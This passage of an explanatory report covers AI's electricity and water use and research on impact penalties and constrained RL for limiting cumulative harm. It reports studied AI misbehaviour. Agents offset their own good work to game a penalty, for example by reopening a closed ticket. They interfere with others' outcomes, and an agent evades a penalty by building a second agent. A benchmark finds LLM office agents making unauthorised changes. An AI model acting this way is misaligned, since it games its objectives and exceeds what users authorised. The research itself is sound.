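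A United Nations University report gives a lower total. *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026) puts data centres' electricity use in 2025 at 448 TWh, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Energy, water use and pollution of AI and data centres* (2026). Both totals are estimates, because many companies disclose too little to calculate an exact figure. The totals most likely differ because the two teams started from different data on what was already running. The UN report's figure is only 8% above the IEA's for 2024, so it may not fully reflect the surge of 2025. The projections for 2030 are nearly the same, at 945 TWh in the report's press release, UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), and 950 TWh from the IEA.

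The 37 TWh uncertainty in the total is about 400 times the electricity that a billion median chat prompts a day would use in a year.

Other estimates per prompt don't change this much. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave an average of 0.34 Wh per ChatGPT prompt without saying what it covered. Windows Central's *They're just hiding the critical information* cites a University of Rhode Island estimate, based on several assumptions, of about 18 Wh per GPT-5 query. It also cites a figure of about 2.5 billion queries a day. Those queries would use 0.3 TWh a year by Altman's figure and 16 TWh, or 3% of the IEA's total, by the university's. The IEA calculates that simple AI text queries would use less than 4 TWh a year if they replaced every conventional internet search.

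BNN Bloomberg puts AI's share of data centre electricity use at about 20%, which would be 90 TWh a year. At 0.24 Wh per prompt, using that much would take about a trillion prompts a day, or 125 for every person on Earth. Most of the electricity must therefore be going to other AI work, such as training, video, long reasoning and agents.

Water leads to the same conclusion. At 0.26 millilitres each, a billion prompts a day use 95 million litres a year, about 0.2% of the 41 billion litres (10.9 billion gallons) that Google consumed in 2025. Google's consumption rose by about 10 billion litres from 2024 to 2025, and median prompts could explain that increase only if people had sent 110 billion more of them every day.

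### A coding agent's thirty-five minutes

An agent may call a model dozens of times for one task and run programs in between. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the electricity a coding agent used on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. The agent used Qwen3.8-27B, an open model of moderate size, on a server with two graphics chips. Each task took 2,989 kilojoules (about 830 Wh) on average, about as much as 3,500 median Gemini prompts.

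The comparison with Gemini is rough. Luo and colleagues ran one agent at a time, whereas a commercial service batches many users' requests on the same machine, so they share its power. Their server drew an average of 1,406 watts, which means a task occupied it for roughly 35 minutes, and the graphics chips sat nearly idle for part of that time while the agent ran tests. The model and hardware were also different, and the measurement covered the server but not the building's cooling. Luo and colleagues warn that results from one server and one model may not carry over to others.

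Their paper does offer a way to estimate how much the lack of batching matters. The agent used about 58 joules for each token, or piece of a word, that it wrote, while the same server used 0.92 joules per token when it was busy with many chat requests. At 58 joules per token, a task that used 830 Wh comes to about 51,000 tokens. At the busy server's rate, writing those tokens would have taken about 13 Wh. That is probably too low, because an agent rereads its growing record of the task at every step. A well-run commercial service would probably use between 13 and 830 Wh per task. Even 13 Wh is more than fifty times the energy of the median prompt.

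| Run a billion times a day | Energy each | Total per year | Share of 485 TWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 Wh | 0.09 TWh | 0.02% |
| Coding task at the busy server's energy per token | 13 Wh | 4.8 TWh | 1% |
| Coding task as Luo and colleagues measured it | 830 Wh | 303 TWh | 62% |

The last two rows use hypothetical task counts, but they show that the future total depends much more on how many agents people run, and how efficiently, than on the number of chat prompts. The IEA also says that video generation, reasoning and agentic tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query than simple text.

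With agents, it also matters whether the footprint is measured per call, per attempt or per finished task. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (Siraj and Barbati, 2026) compares a hypothetical small model that gets each step right 95% of the time with a large one that gets it right 99% of the time but uses ten times the energy per call. In a task of 20 steps that all have to succeed, the small model needs about 2.8 attempts per success and the large one 1.2, so the small model's advantage shrinks from tenfold to about fourfold. In a task of 60 steps, the small model needs about 22 attempts and uses more energy than the large one. Siraj and Barbati found the same reversal when they measured 15 open models. At 100 steps, a model with 1.7 billion parameters used almost four times as much energy per completed task as one with 8 billion, although a limit on energy per call would have favoured the smaller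 model.

### The rebound effect

When something takes less energy, people often use more of it, which offsets some or all of the saving. Economists call this the rebound effect. Suppose people send 100 million prompts a day at 7.9 Wh each, using 790 megawatt-hours, and the energy per prompt then falls to 0.24 Wh. With the same number of prompts, daily consumption would drop to 24 megawatt-hours. If the lower energy use per prompt leads people to send a billion a day, consumption drops only to 240 megawatt-hours, and the rebound cancels 28% of the expected saving. If they send five billion, consumption rises to 1,200 megawatt-hours, more than before the improvement.

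For cumulative harm, a rebound means the number of episodes rises as the harm in each one falls, much as a lower catch limit per trip could lead to more fishing trips. Halving the harm per episode may then cut total harm by much less than half.

The recent figures look like a rebound. According to the IEA, energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by half in 2025. If the tenfold fall had applied to everything those centres did, they would have done fifteen times as much work. The IEA's companion announcement, *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, attributes the growth to more users and to energy-intensive uses such as agents. Major providers reported three times as many active users and five times the revenue.

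But this doesn't show that efficiency caused the growth. The models also improved, and companies built them into products that people were already using. AI-focused data centres also train models, and using less energy per chat prompt does not obviously lead to more training. Measuring a rebound requires estimating how much people would have used AI without the efficiency gains, which can't be done from the IEA's figures.

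The link between efficiency and use is also indirect. Chatbot users don't pay directly for the electricity, so a saving reaches them only if the company passes it on as a lower price, a faster answer or a higher usage limit. A study could compare the change in a model's use after its price fell with the change for similar models whose prices stayed the same. This would measure increased use of the same service but miss new services that become worth offering when computing is cheaper, which may well be the larger effect.

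A company could use its energy savings to let its models reason for longer. Luo and colleagues had their model solve mathematics problems with and without extended thinking, in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers. The energy per token was practically the same either way, but on the harder set of problems the model wrote 75% more tokens with extended thinking, so each problem took about 75% more energy. Switching this feature on for everyone would cancel out an efficiency gain of 40%. The experiment doesn't show why companies adopt the feature.

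### What a user and a grid planner need to know

For somebody deciding whether to ask a chatbot a question, a figure per query is the right kind of information, and it is reassuring. Ritchie calculates that ten queries a day would add about 0.03% to the average British person's electricity use, and a hundred would add 0.3%. She still expects the growth in data centres' demand to be a challenge, particularly locally. The blogger Andy Masley, in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, complains that The Verge's report of the objections to Google's paper would reinforce a widespread false belief that prompting a chatbot adds significantly to a person's water use. He is right that the belief is false, even with water at power plants included, since a hundred prompts would use about a third of a litre.

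Even for a user, 0.24 Wh only approximates the energy that one more prompt adds. It is an average that includes idle machines and cooling, which would keep running if one person sent one prompt fewer. When Luo and colleagues raised their server's output from 401 to 1,494 tokens a second, its power rose only from 1,185 to 1,375 watts. Another request therefore adds very little until the machine is full and the operator has to switch on another. The average is still a fair estimate of the expected effect of one prompt if the operator adds machines in step with demand, as in Kagan's example of a butcher who orders chickens by the crate.

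A user would gain more from knowing which kinds of request use a lot of energy. Ritchie quotes an estimate of nearly 1 kilowatt-hour for a five-second video, about as much as 4,000 median text prompts. She is sceptical of the estimate but knows of few others.

A per-query energy figure is almost useless to a grid planner, who needs to know how many megawatts a particular site will draw at the busiest hour of the year. The IEA says that even this is often uncertain. Operators tend to request larger connections than they need at first and then fill the building gradually. A data centre can lower other customers' prices by sharing the grid's fixed costs if the grid has plenty of spare capacity, but it can raise them if capacity is tight.

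The same is true of water. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) examines the peak demand that data centres place on public water systems, which falls heavily on the few communities that host them. Suppose a town can supply 10 million gallons a day and uses 9 million on the hottest day of summer. A new data centre that averages only 0.3 million gallons a day over the year would still leave the town 0.5 million gallons short if it needed 1.5 million on that day. Neither the data centre's annual total nor the five drops used per query would reveal this shortage.

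Location matters less for carbon dioxide, because a tonne of it warms the climate by the same amount wherever it comes from. This kind of harm is fungible, meaning that a reduction in one place makes up for an equal increase in another. Water is not fungible between river basins. Google reports in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* that its projects returned 7.7 billion gallons in 2025, about 78% of its freshwater consumption. The town with the full pipes benefits only if some of that water went back into its own supply.

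### Figures that would connect the two

A company's electricity use for AI equals the number of tasks of each kind times the mean energy for that kind, summed over all kinds, plus the energy used for training and by idle machines not already counted. If companies published these terms, readers could reconcile per-query figures with total use. Google has published the median energy for one kind of task, but not the mean, the number of prompts, or any of the other terms.

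Ritchie notes that estimates made by dividing the total footprint among activities are often higher than estimates based on the hardware used for one query. If the per-query estimates were added up and compared with the total, the difference would appear as an unexplained remainder.

The companies' environmental reports don't separate AI from other computing either, so researchers have to approximate its share, as de Vries-Gao (2025) points out in *The carbon and water footprints of data centers*. He estimates that AI systems were responsible for between 32.6 and 79.7 million tons of carbon dioxide in 2025. Estimates of AI's electricity use also differ widely. VU Amsterdam reports that he put AI's power demand at up to 23 gigawatts in 2025. Sustained all year, that would be about 200 TWh, more than double the 90 TWh implied by the UN report's 20% share.

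De Vries-Gao wants governments to make operators disclose more, and Bahi and colleagues want mandatory disclosure for large-scale training and deployment. The IEA asks for more systematic reporting, and *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* recommends that data centres report their peak water use. For planners, the most useful addition would be each site's monthly electricity and water use, along with its peak hourly and daily use. For researchers, it would be the mean energy per task and the number of tasks, reported separately for chat, images, video and agents.

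Companies may be reluctant to publish the number of tasks because competitors could use it to work out their costs. An auditor could check the sum in confidence and publish only whether it is correct and each kind of task's share of the total.

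## Do penalties for side effects catch slow damage?

A developer can penalise an agent for using electricity or water because meters already measure both. Much other damage goes uncounted because nobody thought of it beforehand. Some safety researchers have therefore proposed an impact penalty, which applies to any change an agent makes to the world beyond what its task requires. If it worked across many episodes, it would catch slow damage that no developer had foreseen.

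### How an impact penalty works

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write an AI's goal as U = u − μR, where u is its score for the task, R measures its impact on the world, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. Their baseline for measuring impact is the world in which nobody ever switched the AI on. In one version, they describe both worlds with billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI estimates how likely each combination of values is if it is on and if it is off, and R is the largest difference between the two probabilities for any combination.

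Armstrong and Levinstein had in mind a very powerful AI that might turn the whole Earth over to making paperclips, which is nearly the opposite of slow damage. They would not use the AI's own electricity consumption as a variable for measuring impact, but would accept a whole county's if the AI's share is likely to be too small to distinguish from normal variation. They also suggest counting an impact as low when nobody could detect it later, like that of a nineteenth-century Londoner who left no record. A fishing trip that takes 50 kg from a lake holding a million kg of fish would pass both tests, and so would nearly all of the 40,000 trips that empty the lake, if each were judged separately.

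Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, made the idea concrete enough to run. At each step the agent receives r − β × d, where r is the task reward, β is the weight of the penalty, and d is the deviation of the current state from the baseline. They compared three baselines:

- The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began.
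- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since then.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing in place of its last action.

The simplest measure of the deviation is how hard it is to get back to the baseline. This measure reaches its maximum after any irreversible act, so breaking a hundred vases brings the same penalty as breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues introduced relative reachability, which is the average reduction in how easily the agent can reach each possible state. Each broken vase then adds to the penalty because it rules out more states. They tested both measures in a small grid world where a box blocked the agent's way. Agents with the simple measure pushed the box into a corner, where it stuck, while those with relative reachability took a slightly longer route that left the box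 movable.

Relative reachability doesn't suit renewable stocks well. In its undiscounted form it penalizes only irreversible changes. A lake that has lost half its fish can recover if the fishing stops, so the agent would receive no penalty for halving the stock.

### One per cent at a time

Suppose an agent destroys 1% of a stock in every episode, and its baseline is the state of the world at the start of that episode. The agent is penalized for a 1% loss each time, and after 100 episodes about 37% of the stock remains (0.99¹⁰⁰). A complete record of these losses would correctly add up to the missing 63%, but no decision depends on that record. If the task is worth a 1% loss in the first episode, it is also worth a 1% loss in the hundredth, when the stock may be close to collapse.

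In 1995 the biologist Daniel Pauly described a "shifting baseline" in fisheries science. Each generation of scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its careers as normal, so a long decline looks modest to everyone who lives through part of it. An agent that takes a new baseline in every episode makes the same mistake much faster.

Increasing the penalty may not help. The later paper *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) sets β to the highest value at which the agent still completes its task. This is a sensible way to remove needless damage, but it always allows damage that the task requires, such as a fishing agent taking fish. Armstrong and Levinstein also warn that lowering μ step by step from a very high value may lead straight from an AI that does nothing to one that does something dangerous, with no useful setting in between.

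With the stepwise baseline, damage can become part of the baseline even within an episode. The 2020 paper gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. Once the door is open, the vase would break if the agent did nothing, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend a baseline in which the agent has done nothing since the beginning of the episode. That gives the agent a reason to close the door, but a vase that broke in yesterday's episode is still part of today's baseline.

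The charge for the predicted breakage comes from a simulation that compares the world after the agent acts once and then does nothing with the world if it had done nothing. For a fishing trip, this means comparing a lake that loses 50 kg of fish and then recovers without further fishing with one that nobody fished. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that the simulated agent can't follow up its own action. For example, it can jump but can't prepare to land. They suggest simulating the agent's actual policy after the action. If that simulation continued through all the later trips, it would include the collapse. But the comparison would still be with a lake that nobody fishes, so each of the 40,000 trips would be charged for the whole loss.

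### A baseline fixed in the past

Comparing every episode with the stock as it was before the first one does not solve this problem if the penalty is proportional to the loss. In the hundredth episode, the agent is penalized for a 63% loss but can affect only the last 0.37 percentage points of it, because the rest is already gone. It therefore has less reason to hold back than it had in the first episode, when its action removed a full percentage point.

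Squaring the loss would work better, because the hundredth episode's loss of 0.37 points would then add about 47 times as much to the penalty as the first episode's loss of a full point. But the agent would learn this only if it encountered depleted stocks in training, and resets usually prevent that.

A fixed baseline also penalizes the agent for changes that others cause. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in 2018 with a model of a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. A dish moves towards a hungry customer, and the agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it disturbs the dish. With relative reachability and the starting-state baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt because the customer eating it would be an irreversible change. The researchers call this behavior interference. An agent judged against a full lake would similarly benefit from stopping the villagers'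 own fishing or driving off the herons.

Undoing old changes can do harm too. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, point out that people may have made decisions that rely on a change made long ago. If a village has since built houses on the drained edge of the lake, restoring the old shoreline would flood them.

### Switching off one copy or the whole fleet

Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline, the world in which the AI was never on, doesn't shift in this way. Its weakness is that "the AI" can mean one copy or all of them. In the model lake at 3,000 trips a year, 353,000 kg of fish remain at the start of the tenth year. Without any of the trips there would be a million, so the fleet's impact is 647,000 kg. Removing only one trip would delay the collapse by nine hours at most.

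Even those hours may disappear. Armstrong and Levinstein note that if the AI failed to start, people would probably try turning it on again. Likewise, a villager whose fishing agent didn't start would launch another, which would catch the same fish, so the first agent's measured impact would be zero.

So the comparison should switch off the whole fleet, provided that it still includes the fishing people would have done without AI. Developers could use this comparison to evaluate two policies for all copies, such as catching 33 kg per trip and catching 50. It is much less useful for scoring a single trip, because dividing the total among trips is a separate problem.

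Penalizing differences from inaction also gives an agent an incentive to undo good work, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In another of their 2018 tests, the agent earned 50 points for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. With the inaction baseline and discounted relative reachability, it took the vase off, collected the points and put the vase back. The vase would have broken without the agent, so letting it break brought the world closer to the baseline. A support agent could collect its reward for closing a ticket and then reopen it.

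The stepwise baseline prevented offsetting in every version tested. But Lindner and colleagues argue that some offsetting is desirable, such as closing the door on the way to the shop, and the stepwise baseline also removes the incentive for that. This is a serious loss for limiting cumulative harm, because deleting yesterday's log files is also offsetting. Lindner and colleagues consider the problem unsolved.

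### Several low-impact AIs at once

Armstrong and Levinstein do discuss AIs whose impacts combine, and their first example is a useful one. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser can deflect it if given both coordinates of the target. One AI, Alice, calculates the x-coordinate, and another, Bob, calculates the y-coordinate. Each is penalized only for the impact it would have if the other were switched off. The laser would miss in that case, so supplying one correct coordinate would have no impact. Both AIs therefore supply their coordinates, and the laser hits the asteroid.

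The paper ends by noting that a series of low-impact AIs might together have a large harmful impact, although no single one does. It suggests that developers address this by making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, but describes this as a patch that doesn't prove no other problems remain.

Indifference looks like the wrong remedy for slow damage. It could stop AIs from deliberately relying on one another to do something big. But an agent that disregards other copies judges its fishing trip as if nobody else fished the lake, and in that case a 50 kg catch is harmless. In the laser example, this kind of indifference is what allows two negligible contributions to add up to a large effect. The laser example also fails if the two AIs are robots that can see each other, because each has to act as if the other were off while watching it work. Boats on the same lake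 would be in that position.

Naiff and Goel explain that an agent can also evade a penalty on growth in its own abilities by building a second agent whose actions don't count as its own. Penalties for losing abilities don't have this loophole.

### Counting what is left for later agents

Another approach is to reward an agent for the condition in which it leaves the world. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) add a reward for the agent's ability to carry out a possible future task, starting from wherever the current one ends. An agent that breaks a vase can no longer put flowers in it. For simplicity, they consider only one future task after the current one.

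In the sushi restaurant, an agent with this reward took the dish every time, since a future task might involve sushi. A baseline was then added so that the agent no longer gained from preserving tasks that would have become impossible anyway. When the reward was computed exactly, the agent stopped taking the dish and also avoided every side effect in three other tests. When a neural network estimated the reward, the agent still caused about one side effect per episode in the hardest puzzle, compared with three for an agent with no such reward.

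For a shared stock, this correction brings back the shifting baseline. If earlier episodes have cut the stock to 37%, any task that needs a larger stock is already impossible, and the agent gains nothing by making it possible again. Fish that other copies are about to catch also count as lost whatever the agent does. So under the rule that stops an agent from interfering with a customer's lunch, the agent also isn't held responsible for what its own copies do.

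*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) makes the reward depend on other agents' prospects instead of the agent's own future abilities. When an episode ends, the agent receives an extra α × V, where V is the total reward that later agents can expect from the state it leaves behind and α is a "caring coefficient". V can include the reward of anyone who uses the world next, so a landlord's interest in the carpet could count even though the robot has no use for it.

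This was tested in a grid world inspired by Minecraft, where two agents each have to make a box in a factory that opens with a single key. When the agents acted one after the other and α was zero, the first left with the key. With any positive α it returned the key, and with larger values it also carried materials to the factory for the second agent.

In a version where both agents worked at the same time, keeping the key left the first agent with −24 points and the second, which couldn't finish, with −123. Returning it lowered the first agent's score by one point and raised the second's by 90. The first agent therefore returned the key once it weighted the second agent's points at more than 1/90 of its own.

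When a stock shrinks slowly, the penalty's effect depends on how many later agents V includes. Suppose each agent's yield is proportional to the stock it finds, and a careless method gains the first agent 5% of a full yield but destroys 1% of the stock. The next agent loses 1% of a yield, so if V includes only that agent and α = 1, the gain still outweighs the penalty. If V includes 99 later agents, and each also destroys 1% of the stock it finds, the first agent's carelessness reduces their combined yield by about 63% of a full yield, and the penalty outweighs the gain. V must therefore cover every later episode, which again requires an estimate of how many there will be.

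One of their variants gives no credit for leaving later agents better off than they would have been in the starting state. This was meant to discourage harm without requiring help, but in a depleted lake it removes the reward for letting the fish recover. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also acknowledge that real agents don't take turns and that they haven't worked out how to get realistic estimates of V. An agent might also avoid finishing to escape the penalty for the state it leaves, but they prove that the best policy does finish if every step is penalized and later rewards aren't discounted.

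### Side effects of language-model agents

These experiments used simple learners in grid worlds. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures side effects more directly, in agents that work with email and calendars. Its benchmark lists the changes the user has authorised for each of 201 office tasks, and a program flags any others. Eleven language models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Rates ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Asking the agents to confirm actions before taking them cut the rate of unauthorised changes by 52–71% in the three models tested, but also lowered their task completion rate by 13 to 17 percentage points.

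The tasks contain deliberate traps, so ordinary use should produce fewer errors. Each task starts from a prepared state, and the benchmark doesn't measure effects that carry over between sessions. Its results still suggest how damage could build up. The models did worst on ambiguous requests, making unauthorised changes in 38.8% of them. One such request was to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when two emails had that subject. Their error rate was also about twice as high where records depended on one another or related items were in different tools.

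An agent that files a duplicate ticket creates this sort of ambiguity for the next agent. If ambiguity causes the errors, each mistake makes the next one more likely, and a rate measured in a tidy office underestimates the error rate in an office where agents have worked for a year. Running all 201 tasks in the same office, without restoring it between tasks, would show whether the error rate rises.

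## Do safety budgets in reinforcement learning limit the total?

An impact penalty is meant to catch harm that nobody listed in advance. Constrained reinforcement learning trains an agent to keep harm that a developer can name and count, such as metres of carpet or kilograms of fish, within a limit. Most of these limits apply to an episode or to an average over episodes. A smaller body of research limits the total, but under assumptions that large deployments rarely meet.

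### The constrained decision process

Researchers usually model a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes the current state and picks an action, which earns a reward and leads to a new state that depends only on the old state and the action. A constrained decision process adds a cost to each step, which counts harm the way the reward counts progress. Training then looks for the best policy, or rule for choosing actions, that solves

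maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ b.

As before, R and C are an episode's reward and harm. The budget is b, and E[·] is the average over an episode's possible outcomes.

Suppose the can-collecting robot incurs a cost of 1 for every hundred metres of carpet it crosses, and the budget b is 1. It can take a fast route, which brings in 3 cans at a cost of 2, or a slow route along the tiled corridor, which brings in 1 can at no cost. Its best policy within the budget is to choose between them by flipping a coin every evening, which averages 2 cans and a cost of 1. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, note that the best policy under a constraint may have to be random. Each evening the carpet gets either 0 or 2 units of wear, and only the average equals the budget of 1.

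### Four guarantees

A claim that an agent stays within its budget can mean several things. Let K be the number of episodes and Cₖ the expected cost of the policy the agent uses in episode k.

| Guarantee | What stays small or within a limit |
|---|---|
| Average cost | E[C] ≤ b for the finished policy |
| Cancelling violations | the sum of (Cₖ − b) over all K episodes |
| Non-cancelling violations | the sum of max(0, Cₖ − b) over all K episodes |
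| Knapsack budget | the actual cost of all K episodes together, at most B |

The second and third guarantees describe a period of learning, when the policy changes from one episode to the next. In the cancelling sum, an episode under budget counts as a negative number and offsets one that goes over. Efroni and colleagues drew attention to this problem, which they call "error cancellations". *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a vehicle that crashes into a wall and then drives over-cautiously in the next episode, which does nothing to repair the crash. The non-cancelling sum counts only the amounts over budget.

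With a per-episode budget of b = 1, an agent whose cost alternates between 0 and 2 over K episodes has a total cost of K, a cancelling violation of 0 and a non-cancelling violation of K/2. An agent whose cost is exactly 1 in every episode has the same total cost, but both of its violations are 0. The table shows these two agents over a million episodes, along with a third whose cost is 0 in 99 episodes out of 100 and 50 in the other.

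| Cost per episode | Cancelling | Non-cancelling | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates between 0 and 2 | 0 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Always 1 | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 50 once in 100 episodes, otherwise 0 | −500,000 | 490,000 | 500,000 |

The third agent does half as much harm as the second but scores far worse on the stricter measure. That ranking may be right if a cost of 50 means a crash, but not if it means 50 units of carpet wear.

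The total equals K × b plus the cancelling sum, and is at most K × b plus the non-cancelling sum. Theorists try to prove that these sums grow more slowly than K, ideally in proportion to its square root, which would mean that the excess per episode shrinks towards zero as the agent learns. But K × b still grows in proportion to the number of episodes, and no theorem about violations changes that.

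### Where the cancelling comes from

Many practical systems use the Lagrangian method, which trains the agent on R − λC and adjusts the penalty λ during training. After each round, λ changes by η × (cost − b), where η is a small step size, but it never falls below zero. If λ settles, it works as a shadow price, the penalty per unit of harm that would make separate decisions respect the limit b.

Training may not settle on one route. Suppose λ is 0.9 for the robot. The fast route is worth 3 − 1.8 = 1.2 and the slow one is worth 1, so the robot goes fast and incurs a cost of 2. With η at 0.2, λ rises to 1.1. Now the fast route is worth only 0.8, so the robot goes slowly and incurs no cost, and λ falls back to 0.9. The cost alternates between 2 and 0 throughout training.

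Efroni and colleagues proved that the stricter, non-cancelling sum stays small for methods that solve a full planning problem before each episode. For Lagrangian methods, which need less computation, they could prove this only for the cancelling sum and left the stricter one as an open question. Müller and colleagues answered it by adding two terms to the training objective. One rewards the policy for being random, the other pulls λ towards zero, and together they damp the swings. Their proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and they tested the algorithm only in simple environments. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) later reduced the reward lost during learning, also counted without cancelling, to the best possible rate.

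In the robot's case, the damped method would settle close to the coin flip. Its expected cost would then be about 1 every evening, so its non-cancelling violation would stop growing, while the alternating robot's would grow by 1 every second evening. After a year, the two carpets would look the same, but the measured violations would differ because they are based on expected costs.

Other researchers have tightened the limit further by applying it to every episode. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, require every episode to meet a minimum standard of expected performance, because a robot learning to walk should not damage itself on any attempt. They reject the common approach in which a learner builds up credit by playing safe early on and uses that credit to take more risks later. Kitamura,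 Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, also require the expected total of every episode to meet the limit, but think that a limit on every step can be too strict. For example, a drone may use a lot of energy for a moment, provided that it doesn't drain its battery.

*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) limits the cost of each step, and a step below the limit can't make up for one above it. With a limit of 0.05 per step and 20 steps per episode, an agent can incur a cost of 1 in every episode without any violation, for a total of one million over a million episodes. Each of these refinements prevents a kind of harm that looser limits allow, but none of them makes the limit depend on K, the number of episodes.

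### The Craftax experiment

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, compared ways of enforcing a limit in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and makes tools. In one task, the agent should not kill harmless animals such as cows, which are an easy source of food, but it can grow plants instead. In another, each unit of wood it harvests beyond 8 per episode is a violation. A third task, about attacking distant enemies, was uninformative because even an agent with no limits rarely attacked them.

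They tried four training methods:

- a fixed penalty for each violation, which in some versions also ended the episode;
- a weighted sum of the game score and the penalty, with five different weights;
- the Lagrangian method, with average budgets from 0.5 to 4 violations per episode;
- a per-episode rule, which counts the game score only while the episode stays within its own budget.

Under the per-episode rule with a budget of one kill, an episode with a game score of 35 is worth about 34 if the agent kills one animal and about −2 if it kills two. The effect of the next kill therefore depends on how many came before, so the agent also receives a running count of kills, which resets to zero when a new episode starts.

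The study used 183 training runs of a billion steps each. When Singh and colleagues plotted average score against average violation rate, all four methods fell on about the same curve. They had expected this, since an average doesn't show how violations are spread over episodes. They then looked at the worst tenth of episodes for each of three agents with similar average scores in the animal task.

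| Training method | Average score | Episodes with more than one kill | Average kills in worst tenth | Kills per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode rule, budget of 1 | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 | 1.7 |
| Lagrangian, average budget of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 | 1.6 |
| Weighted sum, smallest weight | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 | 3.0 |

The fixed-penalty agents aren't in this comparison because they killed almost nothing and scored about 32. An agent with no limits scored 37.

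The per-episode rule stayed within its budget almost every time without lowering the average score, but it didn't reduce the total. Over a million steps, the agent using this rule would kill about 1,700 animals and the Lagrangian agent about 1,600, a difference too small to mean much with three runs per method. The weighted-sum agent's figure of 2.20 is less informative because that agent killed nearly twice as many animals overall, so its worst episodes were bound to be worse. The fairer comparison is between 1.04 and 1.14, which differ only slightly.

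The gap was much wider in the wood task, where the per-episode agent had 1.14 violations in the worst tenth and the Lagrangian agent had 3.73. Singh and colleagues treat this task as a weaker test, partly because the per-episode agent had little to gain from using its allowance. The task also shows that a per-episode count leaves out the total across episodes. An agent that cuts exactly 8 units of wood in every episode commits no violations, but a million such episodes in a forest that didn't reset would take 8 million units.

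### Which harms offset one another?

Singh and colleagues argue that the right measure depends on whether harm in one episode can be offset in another. Sparing a cow today doesn't bring back the one the agent killed yesterday, so they would judge each episode separately. With a power or bandwidth budget, using less in one episode does make up for exceeding the budget in another, so an average is the right target and a simpler method such as the Lagrangian will do.

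The part about fungible harm is right if the number of episodes is fixed. An average of 1 gigabyte per episode fits a monthly allowance of 1,000 gigabytes if there are 1,000 episodes, but uses three times the allowance if there are 3,000. The average can also fall while total harm stays the same. If 1,000 episodes cause 5 units of harm each, the average is 5. Adding 4,000 harmless episodes lowers the average to 1, but the total is still 5,000. A company could therefore meet an average limit on its agents' harm by giving them more easy, harmless work.

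Whether harm is fungible also depends on the period, since spare capacity at midnight doesn't help a connection that is full at noon.

The argument for judging episodes separately confuses whether good conduct can undo harm with whether harm gets worse when it is concentrated in a single episode. The cow example shows only that good conduct can't undo a killing. For the animals, two deaths in one episode are no worse than one death in each of two episodes. The agent with the per-episode rule killed an animal in more than half of its episodes and stayed within its budget in almost every episode. If none of those deaths can be undone, that is a reason to count all of them across episodes.

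A per-episode limit suits harm that gets worse when it is concentrated. Giving one patient two milligrams too much of a drug can be far more dangerous than giving two patients one milligram too much each, and a drone that drains its battery in flight crashes, however carefully it flew on other days. A limit on the total is better for harms such as carpet wear and wasted minutes, which do not get worse with concentration. Some harms need both limits. For example, an agent that emails strangers should not send fifty messages to one person or one message each to fifty million people.

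### One budget for every episode

The fourth guarantee limits the total directly. It comes from bandits with knapsacks, a problem named after the puzzle of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited size. *A New Benchmark for Online Learning with Budget-Balancing Constraints* (2025) describes the simplest version, in which a learner has B units of a resource to use over T rounds. In each round it chooses an action, then sees the reward and how much of the resource the action used. A null action gives no reward and uses none of the resource, so the learner can always stop using the resource.

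Brantley, Dudík and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings*, extended this to episodes of many steps, with a total budget B that the learner must not exceed over all K episodes. Their algorithm keeps a model of the environment, estimated from the episodes so far. For actions it has rarely tried, it deliberately overestimates the reward and underestimates the consumption, so that it has a reason to try them. Before each episode, it plans the best policy whose expected consumption, according to the model, is at most

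(1 − ε) × B/K.

The small fraction ε is a reserve for mistakes. Suppose it can be proved that, with high probability, errors in the model add at most G units of consumption over all K episodes. Setting ε = G/B makes the planned consumption B − G, so the total, including the errors, stays within B with the same high probability.

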